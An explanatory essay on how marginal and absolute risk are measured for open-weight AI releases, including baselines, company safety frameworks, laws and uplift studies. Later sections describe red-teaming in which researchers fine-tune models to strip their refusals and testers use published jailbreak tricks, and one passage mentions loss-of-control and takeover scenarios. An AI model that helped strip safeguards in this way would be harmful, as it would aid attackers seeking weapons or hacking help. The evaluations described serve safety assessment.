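By the same numbers, delaying release by six months would avoid half of the first year's added risk, or 0.1 points, if no rival were coming. If a rival were due in five months, the delay would avoid only 0.08 points. Either figure could be higher if software companies used the delay to fix their products.

People can also make an increase look larger or smaller by expressing it as a proportion. Going from 1.8% to 2.0% is an 11% rise, while going from 1.0% to 2.0% is a doubling. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, since 5% more deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks.

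Unlike attacks, loss of control cannot happen without AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts most of its calculations by estimating the risk without language models, but notes that loss-of-control scenarios have no such baseline. If an assessor compares a release with a world before AI, the entire chance of a takeover counts as added risk. If the comparison is with a world that already has several models capable of escaping, only the extra chance from one more model counts.

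Nobody can measure real attack risks to a fifth of a percentage point. Williams and colleagues think marginal risk is generally easier to measure than absolute risk, because catastrophes are too rare to provide much evidence. Testers can give two models the same tasks, but this shows a difference in ability, and somebody still has to estimate how much harm follows from it. To do this, the methodology paper breaks a scenario into parts and estimates each one as it would be without language models, drawing on historical frequencies, past incidents and expert opinion. It then estimates what the models add. The result still relies heavily on judgement, but readers can see which baseline it uses.

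### How small increases accumulate

In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen (2025) sort baselines into two groups. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for instance by assuming people have only 2023 technology. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. Alaga and Chen reviewed AI developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about which baseline they used. Standard definitions can also leave the choice open. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines marginal risk as risk beyond that of "existing models or other technologies", which could mean either baseline.

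The choice of baseline matters more with each release, because each new model shifts the post-AI baseline but not the pre-AI one. Suppose a regulator in the invented example lets developers publish any model that adds no more than 0.25 points to the risk from the models already available. If ten developers publish one after another and each adds 0.2 points, the regulator allows every release, even though together they add 2 points.

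| Release | Yearly risk afterwards | Increase over models already available | Increase over no modern AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.0% | 0.2 points | 1.0 points |
| Second | 2.2% | 0.2 points | 1.2 points |
| Third | 2.4% | 0.2 points | 1.4 points |
| Fourth | 2.6% | 0.2 points | 1.6 points |
| Tenth | 3.8% | 0.2 points | 2.8 points |

Each of the ten releases stays within the regulator's limit of 0.25 points, but together they raise the risk by 2 points. If the regulator had instead limited the total increase over a world without modern AI to 1.5 points, it would have stopped the fourth release.

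Alaga and Chen warn of this outcome, in which each model looks safe while the total danger becomes unacceptable. Williams and colleagues compare it to a frog that fails to notice the water slowly heating up. A developer could also deliberately get around the limit by splitting a release. A model that added 0.4 points would fail, but the developer could publish a weaker version first and the full one a few months later, each adding 0.2 points.

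"Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations" is stricter. It calls comparisons between a developer's current and previous open-weight releases "a slippery slope" and warns that using existing models as the baseline could make risk grow exponentially. In the example above, risk grows linearly because each release adds the same amount. It would grow exponentially if the regulator let each release raise the current risk by a fixed percentage. Ten increases of 10% would take the risk from 1.8% to about 4.7%.

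Risk does not have to accumulate this way. The table assumes that every new model gives attackers something they did not have, but ten models of nearly equal ability would give them much the same help. Defences can also improve. If better security reduced the risk by 0.2 percentage points a year, and developers published one such model a year, the total would stay at 1.8%. Tse and colleagues allow for this by making their thresholds depend partly on how well society can withstand the harm at the time of release.

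A drawback of a pre-AI baseline is that it can show that the total risk is too high without showing that a particular developer can do much about it. Suppose a small company wants to publish a model no better than several already on Hugging Face. The model might help attackers much more than web search does, so it would fail the test. But withholding it would hardly affect attackers, who could use the others.

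It therefore makes sense to use both baselines, a post-AI baseline to estimate what one decision would change and a pre-AI baseline to track total risk. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they are using, disclose more about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce total risk before it becomes unacceptably high. Because no government can switch off open weights, reducing the total means strengthening defences or stopping later releases.

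Tse and colleagues combine several comparisons. They would require the most intensive testing for open models more capable than the best closed ones, standard tests for those that equal them, and lighter checks for those well below. On its own, this rule would allow the same gradual increase in risk, because a model well below the frontier in 2028 may be more dangerous than any model of 2026. They also set fixed "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and ask developers to review periodically whether models' growing abilities have changed what should be released.

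Other industries more often use fixed limits on absolute risk. In American aviation, Ziosi and colleagues note, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely should have a probability of no more than 1 in a billion per flight-hour. In British nuclear power, an annual risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. AI companies instead mostly set limits on what a model can do, partly because nobody knows how to calculate such probabilities for AI.

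European transport regulators use a relative standard called GAMAB, a French abbreviation for "globally at least as good", which requires that a new system be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Applied to open weights, this rule would block any model that helped attackers even slightly more than the models already public. It would therefore prevent the step-by-step increase in the table, but it would also block many useful models. Ziosi and colleagues list as an unsolved problem how to measure AI risk in a way that is comparable between companies and also captures accumulation.

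### When a similar model is already available

Developers often justify a release by pointing to an open model that can already do the same things. For deliberate misuse, this argument depends on the three conditions from Williams and colleagues: attackers know about the other model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both.

Williams and colleagues question whether attackers would know which models are most capable, because information about a model's dangerous abilities may not be public, and attackers may choose a famous model over a more capable one they have never heard of. Suppose that, in the invented example, existing open models add 0.6 points when only four in five interested attackers know about them. An equally capable model with enough publicity to reach the rest would add about 0.15 points, despite having no new abilities.

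Williams and colleagues expect switching to be easy in most cases. But some models need more computing power or are harder to connect to other software, and moving from a closed model to an open one may be relatively costly. Moving between two open models of similar size is probably easier, so this condition is more likely to hold when the baseline is another open model.

Attackers could also combine the models, for example by using one to plan an intrusion and another to write the code. The new release would then add risk even if it were no better than the older model overall.

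Before considering any of these conditions, a developer has to know what the other model can do and how well its safeguards work. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can reliably find this out, because it is hard to assess even one's own model. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections while it was still working out whether the model needed them. Competitors may also exaggerate their models' abilities or keep some safeguards secret, and a company under commercial pressure may be too quick to conclude that a rival is more dangerous. An open-weight baseline is easier to assess because a developer can download the rival model and test it.

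### "Everyone else is doing it"

Another problem arises when two rivals each claim that the other will publish anyway. Suppose two developers have equally capable new models and all three conditions hold. One publishes in January, expecting the other to follow in June, and calculates that it has added about 0.08 points that year. In June, the other finds that an equal model is already public and calculates that it is adding nothing.

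Both developers' arithmetic is correct, but their calculations together account for only 0.08 points of added risk in the first year and none afterwards. The yearly risk has actually risen by 0.2 points and will stay at that level. If both had held back, it would have remained at 1.8%. "Risk thresholds for frontier AI" warns that companies that allow for their competitors' expected models could each behave recklessly because they expect the others to. Some company safety policies already permit comparisons with competitors, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marked Google DeepMind's policy down for this.

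David Krueger, who co-wrote "Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy", rejects this way of thinking in the blog post *Marginal risk is BS*. The post is about building dangerous AI systems, but its arguments apply equally to publishing them. Krueger imagines a laboratory that works on dangerous viruses with such poor security that it has a 1% chance of causing a pandemic each month. This would not become acceptable if another laboratory were equally careless.

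The example is a persuasive argument against the excuse but a weaker one against marginal risk as a measure. A 1% monthly chance of a pandemic is about 11% over a year. If two such laboratories have independent accidents, the chance of at least one pandemic is about 21%. The second laboratory therefore adds about 10 percentage points, and an assessor who calculated its marginal risk would want to close it. Marginal risk becomes small only when the dangers overlap, as they do when a terrorist could use either of two similar models and needs only one.

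Krueger also objects on moral grounds. People sometimes accept "everyone else is doing it" as an excuse, but Krueger doubts that most would accept it from someone who puts everybody's life at risk. Williams and colleagues similarly find it hard to imagine an aviation regulator letting an airline relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

A stronger objection is that the reasoning discourages cooperation. If every developer treats its rivals' behaviour as fixed, none has a reason to propose an agreement that would change it. Krueger directs this objection more at policies that make such reasoning normal than at a single company's decision. In the case of open weights, a developer that knows a rival will publish next week may be right that waiting would achieve nothing, but a government that accepted this argument from every developer would give up the chance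 to restrain them all.

Krueger adds that there are only three to ten leading AI developers, so one developer's share of the risk should be at least about a tenth of the total. If the total risk is human extinction, a tenth of it is still far too much. And if ten companies each raise the risk by 1% in a month, the total rises by 10%, so a limit on each company does not control how fast overall risk grows. Krueger suggests that limiting that rate would be more consistent, but has not seen anyone propose it.

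A commenter disputed the claim about shares with a hypothetical example. Suppose three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone, and the first such system has only a 10% chance of being safe. The chance of disaster is 72% with one developer, 86.4% with two, and 89.28% with three. The third developer adds less than 3 percentage points, far less than a third of the total, because one of the other two would probably have caused the disaster anyway.

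Krueger conceded that the estimate had been naive but replied that it works better when the risks are smaller. For example, if three developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, the total risk is about 2.97%, and the third developer adds 0.98 percentage points, almost exactly a third. Krueger also acknowledged that the risks are probably not independent. Developers use similar technology, so if one model is unsafe, the others may well be too, and each additional developer then adds less risk. But the commenter agreed with Krueger that such calculations ignore possible coordination, and pointed out that an agreement is more likely to break down when more companies are involved.

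Whether developers could cooperate depends partly on what they want. Krueger observes that a developer who believed its project was likely to destroy the world would have little reason to start it. If all developers believed this, they would be in a stag hunt, a game in which everyone does best by cooperating as long as the others do. A credible promise might then be enough to secure cooperation. In a prisoner's dilemma, each developer gains by breaking the agreement even if the others keep it, so somebody has to enforce the rules. Open release looks more like a prisoner's dilemma when a company expects to gain customers and prestige from publishing while other people bear most of the harm.

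Another commenter thought Krueger had missed the reason people give for building advanced AI, which is that their work improves the chances of a good outcome, not that it adds only a little harm. Krueger replied that the criticism was of the use of marginal risk as an official standard, whatever individuals believe. Many supporters of open weights would give the commenter's reason, since they expect releases to help defenders and safety researchers. Showing that a release has low marginal risk does not establish these benefits.

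Courts sometimes hold people liable for harm even though others would have caused it anyway. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who spends time at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. Each mining company can truthfully argue that the worker would have become ill anyway, because the other four also failed to provide protection. If courts held a company liable only when the harm would not have happened but for its conduct, all five would escape liability for an illness they caused together. Courts in some jurisdictions set that test aside and hold each company liable.

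Williams and colleagues think companies whose models contribute to the same harm, such as fake sexual images of one person, could face claims similar to those over asbestos. They also suggest that a company is more vulnerable to such claims if it recognised a danger, took precautions and later dropped them because a competitor had none, since it could hardly argue that the harm was unforeseeable. A developer that withheld a model's weights for safety reasons and then published them to keep up with a rival might be in that position. The comparison is imperfect because an asbestos mine exposes its workers directly, whereas a published model usually harms someone only after another person decides to misuse it. Williams and colleagues do not attempt a full legal analysis.

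## Baselines in company policies, laws and government plans

Many companies and governments have written baselines into their rules, often implicitly. A few words in a footnote or definition can determine whether a developer may relax its precautions after a rival publishes a dangerous model.

Suppose a Chinese company publishes the weights of a model that can help someone with a science degree make a known biological weapon. An American company then finishes a closed model with the same ability. Some rules would still require the American company to take the same precautions, while others would let it take fewer because attackers can download the Chinese model anyway.

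### Comparisons with competitors

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, which are policies for preventing catastrophic harm from their most capable models. Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) found that at least six frameworks referred to the risk a model adds to that already posed by competitors' models. The six came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. Some did so only implicitly, and only OpenAI and Anthropic explained why they made the comparison.

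The researchers worried most about a race to the bottom, in which one careless developer lowers the standard for every company that compares itself with that developer. Open weights make this worse because a published model stays available as a comparison. If the model is closed, the careless company can later add safeguards, and its rivals then lose their excuse for lower standards.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

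In April 2025 OpenAI added a section called "Marginal risk" to its main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*. Under this section, OpenAI may reduce the safeguards it requires for its own models if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company must rigorously confirm that the situation has changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's.

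That last condition is easy to meet when the rival's model has open weights. Users can remove the refusals from the Chinese model in the example, so almost any filter on OpenAI's service would be more protective. The condition about overall risk is a more serious limit, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that condition.

OpenAI was still applying this policy in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in its upcoming Astra model. By then it had also published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it complies with Californian and European law. The framework uses a much older baseline. A model reaches the middle of three danger levels for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with unlimited use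 of the "tools available in 2021", the year before ChatGPT appeared.

Because later releases cannot change what was available in 2021, OpenAI in the example would have to classify its own model as dangerous under the second document, though the first might still let it weaken the safeguards. The documents are compatible, since the second is used to measure what a model can do and the first governs how OpenAI responds. But someone who read only about the 2021 baseline would think OpenAI's rules were stricter than they are.

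Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions in response to a competitor only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting the government. In October 2024 the company widened this exception, saying it might lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protection, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It promised in that case to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

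The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July no longer contains the exception for reckless rivals, but this does not make the policy stricter. The exception was needed when Anthropic promised to keep its models' absolute risk acceptable whatever other developers did. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version included a commitment to pause if Anthropic could not do so. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the promise with two lists: what it plans to do regardless of others, and what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says it cannot commit to following the second list unless others do too, because if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

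Anthropic can therefore still argue that its models add little risk. But if it concludes that the risk from the whole industry is high and goes ahead partly because of such an argument, it must now publish a comparison with its competitors, explain how this affected the decision, set out the benefits and describe its efforts to get governments to regulate. If the argument plays a major role, the board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must approve the report. These steps would make a weak argument easier to spot, but they don't limit the risk itself.

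Some of Anthropic's comparisons with competitors commit it to more caution. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a model able to automate AI research can show that catastrophic risk is contained, it promises to match or exceed their protections, and to delay its own models until it does. It also promises to delay if it is clearly ahead of everyone else and cannot yet make a strong safety case. This second promise would lapse if a rival released an equally capable open model, because Anthropic would no longer be ahead.

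For weapons, Anthropic relies mostly on fixed standards. It plans to keep protections at least as strong as its current ones on any model that could help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons, so the Chinese release in the example would not change that plan. For new kinds of weapons, it asks whether a model could replace one of the few specialists a team would otherwise have to recruit. According to a footnote, "otherwise" means in a world with only "the best AI models as of 2023".

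### Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also combines a fixed baseline with a moving one. A model reaches a critical level for weapons or cyberattacks if it adds severe expected harm, measured, according to a footnote, "relative to a baseline without generative AI". When Google then decides whether the risk left after safeguards is acceptable, it may consider what other public models can do. If those models are similarly capable and have few protections, Google reasons, the risk added by its own release "is likely low". In the example, a Google model would reach the critical level, and the Chinese model would then count in favour of releasing it.

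Google's policy also allows for open-weight releases. The company recommends a level of protection against theft for each kind of dangerous model, but it can accept less if similar models are no better protected, or if it decides that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks". This clause applies even to models that could fully automate the work of Google's own AI researchers. Google would still have to find the remaining risk of harm acceptable before releasing such a model, and it does not explain how it would weigh the benefits. The clause is still more direct than most of the other policies, which discuss benefits only in general terms.

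Microsoft makes the most explicit comparison with open models. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), a February update of its 2025 policy, retains a sentence about the uplift a model provides over existing tools, "including currently available open-weights models". Because of the word "currently", each stronger open release reduces the uplift that Microsoft would measure for its next model. This comparison is only one part of Microsoft's assessment, which also covers society's defences. Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce.

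Amazon's wording is harder to interpret. Under its February 2025 framework, which Williams and colleagues quote, the test is how much more a model would help an attacker than "other publicly available research or existing tools", such as internet search. That example suggests a baseline without AI, but a downloadable language model is an existing tool too. The ambiguity matters because Amazon has just published the weights of its Ergo model, which might give an attacker considerably more help than a search engine but almost none beyond what Kimi K3.1 Pro already offers.

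### Meta and "uniquely enable"

Meta's first framework, also from February 2025, made its top danger level very hard to reach. A model qualified only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". If two open models could each help someone make the same weapon, neither would qualify, because the other could provide the same help.

Meta replaced this test in April 2026. Under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, a model reaches the "high" level if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophic scenario. Two models can both do that, so Meta's model could now be rated "high" even though the Chinese model exists. Meta would then have to add safeguards that reduce the risk to "moderate or lower" before release. The phrase "uniquely enable" remains in part of the definition of the "critical" level, for risks that Meta cannot reduce given how it plans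 to release the model.

The change probably matters most for Meta's open models. No known safeguard works reliably after a model's weights are released, so applying the new test strictly would make it very difficult for Meta to publish a model that reached the "high" level.

Meta also uses a fixed baseline to choose which catastrophes the policy covers, including only those that people cannot cause with existing tools "without access to general-purpose AI". Separately, Meta tests comparable models from other developers and publishes their results beside its own, so readers can see both how dangerous a Meta model is and how much it differs from the others.

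| Company | Fixed baseline | Baseline that moves with others' releases | Position the wording favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Tools of 2021 | Rivals' models with weaker safeguards | Caution when classifying a model, added risk when choosing safeguards |
| Anthropic | Best AI models of 2023, for new weapons | Rivals' models, with published reasons | Caution on weapons, added risk for the most advanced models |
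| Google DeepMind | No generative AI | Similar public models | Added risk, with room for open release |
| Microsoft | Public information, for the lowest danger level | Open-weight models available now | Added risk |
| Amazon | Internet search and public research | Perhaps AI models, as "existing tools" | Unclear |
| Meta | No general-purpose AI | Only where "uniquely enable" survives | Testing and safeguards before release |

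Fixed baselines are more common in these policies than the 2025 finding about competitors might suggest. Companies mostly use fixed baselines to decide whether a model is dangerous, and moving baselines to decide how to respond. Only the second decision affects the public, so a fixed threshold alone does not prevent the gradual build-up of risk that moving baselines allow.

### California's exclusion for public information

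California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. The act defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

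The Act excludes risk from information that a model provides if the information is "otherwise publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source "other than a foundation model" (a large general-purpose AI model). The exclusion covers a dangerous method that is also in a textbook, but not one whose only other source is the Chinese open model.

A new open model does not directly change this pre-AI baseline, but it could do so indirectly. If someone posted the Chinese model's instructions on an ordinary website, a developer could argue that the instructions were now publicly accessible from another source. The exclusion also covers only information. A model that works out why a particular user's experiment failed may be giving help that no document contains, and a model that breaks into a computer network is doing much more than providing information.

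The baseline favours caution because developers cannot excuse a dangerous model by pointing to a similar one. The Act as a whole, which applies to both open and closed models, is milder because it mostly requires disclosure and does not set a maximum risk or ban publishing weights.

Companies can also use one definition of catastrophe to comply with the law and another for their own decisions. OpenAI adopts the figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion in its governance framework but says its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic's voluntary policy uses the term in its "plain meaning", and the company addresses SB 53 in separate documents.

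### Two comparisons in the EU's code

In the European Union, developers can follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. The Act exempts open-source developers from some paperwork unless their models carry systemic risk.

Under Commitment 6 of the code, developers must protect their models against theft and tampering. A model is exempt if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" whose weights anyone can download. The rationale is that a thief has little reason to steal a model when a better one is free. The baseline rises whenever a stronger open model is released. At the current pace, a leading closed model might qualify for the exemption within months, although it could keep an advantage in particular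 skills for longer.

This exemption mostly helps developers of closed models, who can spend less on security once an open model overtakes theirs. It does not make open release easier. Williams and colleagues read it as letting companies compare their models with open ones when deciding on security, but found it less clear whether companies could do the same when choosing safeguards against misuse.

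The code does allow one safety comparison. A developer can skip some checks, including evaluation by independent outsiders, if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model. The developer must know the reference model well, including its abilities and safeguards, and must have no reasonable grounds to think that its risks are unacceptable. The Chinese model in the example would not qualify, so the American company could not use it to avoid an outside evaluation.

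This baseline also moves, because new reference models can qualify over time, but a reckless release should not change it. It differs greatly from the competitor clauses in company policies, which let a company relax its safeguards because a rival's are weak. It favours people who want testing before release, while sparing developers from repeating tests on models that resemble ones already judged safe. Open-weight models may be easier to use as references because a rival can inspect them directly, but a developer cannot learn everything it would need to know from the weights alone.

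### The American testing framework

In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary review of advanced AI models before release. At first it was unclear what this meant for open-weight models. In July the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said that the order included "open-source scanning and deconfliction" and that the country needed a stronger open-source ecosystem, according to Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models* (2026). Reflection AI, an American developer of open models, and other firms had recently proposed a separate framework for open models. The White House did not rule out further executive action.

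Such a framework could make it easier to release American open models that are no more capable than the leading Chinese ones. The baseline would then be the best open model already available, and Chinese companies would in effect set the American limit. Each stronger release from Moonshot or DeepSeek would raise that limit, whether or not anyone had found that level of ability safe. The rule would favour open release, and it would restrict few current American open models, because the leading ones trail the Chinese ones. It would mainly affect a company such as OpenAI or Google if it wanted to publish the weights of its strongest closed model.

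Officials showed the testing framework to companies on 4 August. According to Axios' *Scoop*, it covers only closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, without clearly defining either condition. Companies can submit such a model up to 30 days before release. During the review they must limit their own employees' access to it, store it in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs of who uses it. The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after release.

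The "state-of-the-art" baseline moves as better models appear, so a closed model that qualifies for review this year may not qualify next year, even though its abilities are the same. The framework has no baseline for open models. If an American company developed an open model as capable as the best closed ones, the government would not review it under these rules, while a closed competitor could face a month of checks.

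This is the opposite of Amodei's proposal, which would apply the same tests to every sufficiently capable model. This approach favours open release, but officials could still use the reviews of closed models to anticipate what open models will soon be able to do, as NTIA recommended in 2024.

The practical argument for the exclusion is that the framework depends on companies' willingness to cooperate, and Chinese developers have little reason to. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". The argument doesn't apply to American open models, which the framework also excludes even though their developers could volunteer. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, thought the exclusion might help Chinese open-source companies.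 Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution concluded that the administration seemed more afraid of a few closed companies dominating AI than of Chinese competition.

The exclusion may not be permanent, since officials told companies at the same August meeting that they were considering adding open-weight models (Mitchell 2026, *SCOOP*). Restrictions on Chinese models would probably come through other measures, such as the disclosure rule under consideration in November. Early that month, the administration was still refusing to release information about the testing framework, according to The Information. Outsiders therefore cannot check how officials decide which models are state-of-the-art, or whether they have changed the treatment of open ones.

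## What tests in biology and cybersecurity show

To apply any baseline, a company or government must measure how much a model would help an attacker. Testers have two main methods. In an uplift trial, they give one group of people a model and another group only the comparison tools, then see which group does better. In a benchmark, they give the task to the model itself and compare its score with those of other models or human experts. Trials are better evidence of what people could do with a model, but they are slow and expensive, so much of the evidence about particular open-weight models comes from benchmarks.

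### Early trials in biology

In 2023 Gopal and colleagues asked people at a hackathon to pretend they wanted to cause a pandemic and to seek help from Llama 2. The ordinary version mostly refused. A version the researchers had fine-tuned to remove its refusals gave some participants nearly all the information they wanted. But Kapoor and colleagues pointed out that the study did not compare the results with what people could find on the internet alone.

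Two trials published in January 2024 compared people who had a language model and the internet with people who had only the internet. The research organisation RAND gave twelve teams of three people up to seven weeks to plan a biological attack in an invented scenario. Four teams had only the internet, while the other eight could also use one of two language models, which RAND did not name. Experts found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. OpenAI put written questions to 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and let half of each group use GPT-4 as well as the internet. Accuracy scores were higher with GPT-4, by 0.88 points out of 10 among the biologists and 0.25 among the students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

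Both trials used web search as the baseline, so they measured what AI added to older technology. They could not show whether publishing a model's weights adds anything when closed models are already available. The trials also tested models from 2023 or earlier, so they are poor evidence about models released now.

### Novices with newer models

Trials of newer models found larger effects on written work. In May 2025 Anthropic reported a trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those with only the internet. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on eight sets of biology tasks, from multiple-choice questions to programming. Ten participants came from fields such as English and philosophy, and 47 had scientific or technical training and could program.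 Novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet.

Making a working virus takes much more than a good plan. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether models help people in a laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no instructions for the experiments. Seventy-six participants could use the internet but not language models. The other 77 could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

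Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without, but the difference could be due to chance. The group with models also got further through the experiments, with more people reaching 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

For one task, the models often suggested the wrong genetic sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, participants with access to the models became less convinced that the models were helping.

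So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have slightly reduced people's chances or more than doubled them. Quoting only the 5.2% and 6.6% makes the result sound more reassuring than it is.

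Web search was again the baseline, and the models were all closed. But since the filters were off, the trial gives some idea of how much an open model of the same ability would have helped a beginner in 2025. Open models have since become at least that capable. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), rated Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.2 about equal overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out several months after the trial ended. A beginner with one of today's open models might therefore do better than the participants did in 2025.

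### OpenAI's attempt to misuse gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the method, malicious fine-tuning, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build such a model from scratch. They then used OpenAI's own training methods to fine-tune gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, as such an attacker might.

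The researchers first rewarded the model for obeying unsafe requests until it rarely refused. This did not damage its other abilities. For biology, they then trained it on specialist questions and on using a web browser, and for hacking, on 264 puzzles from security competitions.

The biology training worked fairly well, partly because the model had stopped refusing. The model still did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The hacking training achieved very little. In simulated computer networks, no version of gpt-oss completed an attack without hints, and neither did o3, then OpenAI's leading reasoning model. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker could try that many times on a private copy of the software, but would probably attract attention on a live system.

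OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other open models and with o3, and these comparisons answer different questions.

The open models were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. In biology, the maliciously trained gpt-oss was generally the strongest, but only slightly. In tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model on average. Wallace and colleagues did not train the rival models for harm, so these results probably overstate how much gpt-oss added. On most of the tests, at least one existing open model did about as well as the ordinary gpt-oss without a browser. The marginal risk does look small when measured against the best open models of the time.

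The comparison with o3 served partly as an upper estimate of gpt-oss's absolute risk. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" danger level, and the maliciously trained gpt-oss scored lower than o3 on almost all of OpenAI's own tests. The conclusion that gpt-oss was also below "High" therefore depends on whether OpenAI judged o3 correctly. OpenAI was already treating a newer closed model, ChatGPT Agent, as "High" in biology.

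o3 was also a baseline for marginal risk. In biology, OpenAI used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent what an attacker might get by tricking the public service. The comparison therefore understates how much gpt-oss would help attackers who could not do that.

Neither comparison used web search as a baseline. Hong and colleagues' trial also gives reason to doubt that benchmark scores translate directly into laboratory success.

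Wallace and colleagues acknowledged most of these limits. They called their results noisy and said their training data was small. They also shared the worry that small increases from successive open releases could add up to a "High" risk. OpenAI deserves credit for attacking its own model before release and publishing the results, although it also set the standard the model had to meet.

### How far open models trail at hacking

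Benchmarks are more convincing in cybersecurity than in biology, because an AI agent can carry out much of an attack on a computer by itself. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open models trailed closed ones by finding, for each open model, an older closed model that performed about as well. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the leading open models trailed by four to seven months. For open models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

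The shorter figure comes from 70 tasks that each test a particular skill, such as finding flaws in websites or breaking encryption. GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 from November 2025.

The seven-month figure comes from longer simulated attacks. In one called The Last Ones, a model must complete 32 steps to break into a company network with about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse. AISI treats the seven-month figure as weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations. They are also easier than many real attacks, since nobody defends the network and there are no consequences for setting off an alarm.

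CAISI reached a similar conclusion about GLM-5.2 in the same month. It also rated the model's hacking ability as equal to that of Opus 4.6, four months behind. GLM-5.2 solved 39.3% of 285 difficult hacking puzzles, compared with 70.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 65.6% for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April and offered only to selected organisations.

CAISI also tested GLM-5.2's safeguards. The model refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose, even when testers used published tricks to get around the refusals. But it never refused on ten tasks that involved developing a working attack step by step. In biology, it answered more sensitive questions than the American models but fewer than other Chinese models.

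The baseline in both studies is a closed model. CAISI switched off the outer safeguards on the American models, such as filters, to see what they could do at their best. The gap therefore shows how far Zhipu trails American developers, but not how GLM-5.2 compares with a public American service that has its filters on. For a criminal choosing between those two, GLM-5.2 may already have been the more useful model.

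The real gap may also have been slightly smaller, because AISI did not try to maximize the open models' performance and CAISI left GLM-5.2's built-in refusals in place.

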